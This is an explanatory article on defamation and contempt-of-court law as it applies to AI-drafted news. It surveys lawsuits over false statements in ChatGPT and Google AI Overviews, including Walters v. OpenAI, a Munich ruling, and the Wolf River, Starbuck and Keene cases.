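Defamation is, roughly, publishing a false statement that damages an identifiable person's reputation. In the United States, the claimant generally has to prove that the statement is false and that the publisher was at fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In England, by contrast, publishers who rely on truth as a defence have to prove that the statement is true.

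In many countries, including England and the United States, someone who repeats a defamatory allegation can be liable as if they had made it themselves, even if they attribute it to its source. If a neighbour tells a reporter that the treasurer is a thief, the sentence "a neighbour says the treasurer is a thief" may be accurate and still defame the treasurer.

Reporters can cover trials because the law makes an exception, usually called a privilege, for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. If an accountant testifies that the treasurer stole the money, an outlet can report the testimony even if it later proves false. Courts usually tolerate errors that leave the main point intact. But an outlet can lose the privilege if it presents testimony as fact, reports only the accusation, or adds a motive that nobody mentioned in court. All three faults are common in AI drafts.

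The privilege also has limits that a model is unlikely to detect. It may not cover what a lawyer says on the courthouse steps, and some US states do not extend it to a complaint that no judge has acted on yet. A company's accusation that a rival faked a security finding is not part of an official proceeding, so a reporter covering a technical dispute may have less protection than one covering a trial.

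Contempt of court law protects the trial, not anyone's reputation, so even a true statement can be contempt. In England and Wales, an outlet can commit contempt, even unintentionally, by publishing something that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to an active case. A criminal case usually becomes active when the police make an arrest. An AI model asked to add background about a defendant may find an old conviction that the jury is not allowed to know about. If the outlet published it, a correction the next morning would not help if a juror had already read the story, and the judge might have to restart the trial with a new jury.

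Judges in some countries can also postpone reports of a hearing or forbid the press to name someone. A search tool may show the name from a foreign site without mentioning the order. In the United States, the First Amendment makes such restrictions much rarer.

### When a publisher used AI

An outlet that publishes an AI draft is in much the same legal position as one that publishes a reporter's draft. It chose to publish the words, so "the AI wrote it" is not in itself a defence. Where fault matters, a court may ask what the outlet did to check the draft, so the claim sheet is worth keeping. A prompt correction can reduce damages in many places, though it does not necessarily end the case.

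The Irish DJ Dave Fanning is suing both the publisher BNN, which put his photograph on its article about another broadcaster's trial, and Microsoft, whose MSN service allegedly republished the article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case*.

In January 2024 Fanning's lawyers asked Ireland's High Court for permission to serve legal papers on BNN in Hong Kong, The Irish Times (2024) reported. The court heard that the article was removed the day after publication, according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. No later ruling appears to have been reported, so Fanning's claim that the article defamed him remains an allegation.

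### When an AI company's product wrote the statement

The law is less settled for a company whose AI assistant writes an answer, because no editor approved the words and the company may not have known about them. The company can argue that users would not take the answer as fact, or that the material came from other people's websites. US law generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether this covers text that a company's own model writes.

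The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's false summary of a lawsuit. OpenAI won, in the first known US case of its kind to reach a decision. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, the Georgia court held that the output could not reasonably be understood as stating facts, and that OpenAI had not acted with negligence or actual malice. The court emphasised ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers and the user's duty to check.

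A court in Munich took nearly the opposite view in 2026. Two local publishers had sued Google over AI Overviews that linked them to scams. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the software had confused the publishers with dubious companies and invented connections between them. German case law protects search engines from direct liability for listing other people's pages. The court held that this protection did not cover the Overviews, because Google's software evaluates the results and presents them in its own words.

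Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that an Overview is "a self-contained statement" and that readers had no sign that it was unreliable. This reasoning fits research showing that chatbot users seldom click through to the sources. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80 per cent of the legal costs. According to PPC Land, one of the searches in evidence, made on 10 February 2026 after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning, produced a similar answer.

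The ruling is not final. Google described the errors as "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal, according to Foo's Reuters report, *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). Reports differ on the date of the ruling. Connor's story of 12 June says the court ruled that day, but PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* dates the judgment to 28 May and gives the case number, 26 O 869/26. A reporter can use the case number to check the date in the judgment.

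The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google in Minnesota. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices, and that none of the pages Google cited contained this claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the Overviews. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

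Google tried to move the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, sent it back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. His decision did not consider whether the Overviews were false or defamatory, so "Google loses AI defamation ruling" would be a poor headline for it. No later ruling appears to have been reported. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the case stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial losses.

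Two other US cases have got past an early stage. In one, *Starbuck v. Google*, a Delaware judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss claims by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck that Google's chatbot Bard had spread false sexual assault accusations against him. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", according to Claims Journal (2026). Starbuck's claims have not been proven.

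The other case shows why an outlet or an AI company should act quickly on a complaint. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google showed an AI Overview containing the false claim that he was serving a life sentence, wrongly credited to Wikipedia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on a small site that follows AI lawsuits, Keene says he complained several times and received a private apology. He alleges that the claim appeared in another Overview in June 2026, and that others contained further false claims about his past as late as September. He argues that Google's failure to fix the errors after he complained shows actual malice, which he must prove because the court is treating him as a limited public figure.

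Google has argued in the case that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from reading its Overviews as fact, Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported in January. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, finding that the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported the filing the next day.

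The amended complaint would be a good test for an AI summary. On its first page, Keene seeks at least $2,500,000, but later passages put the amount at "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. Bot Mutiny gives both figures and notes that the complaint doesn't explain the difference. A model asked how much Keene wants would probably give only one figure.
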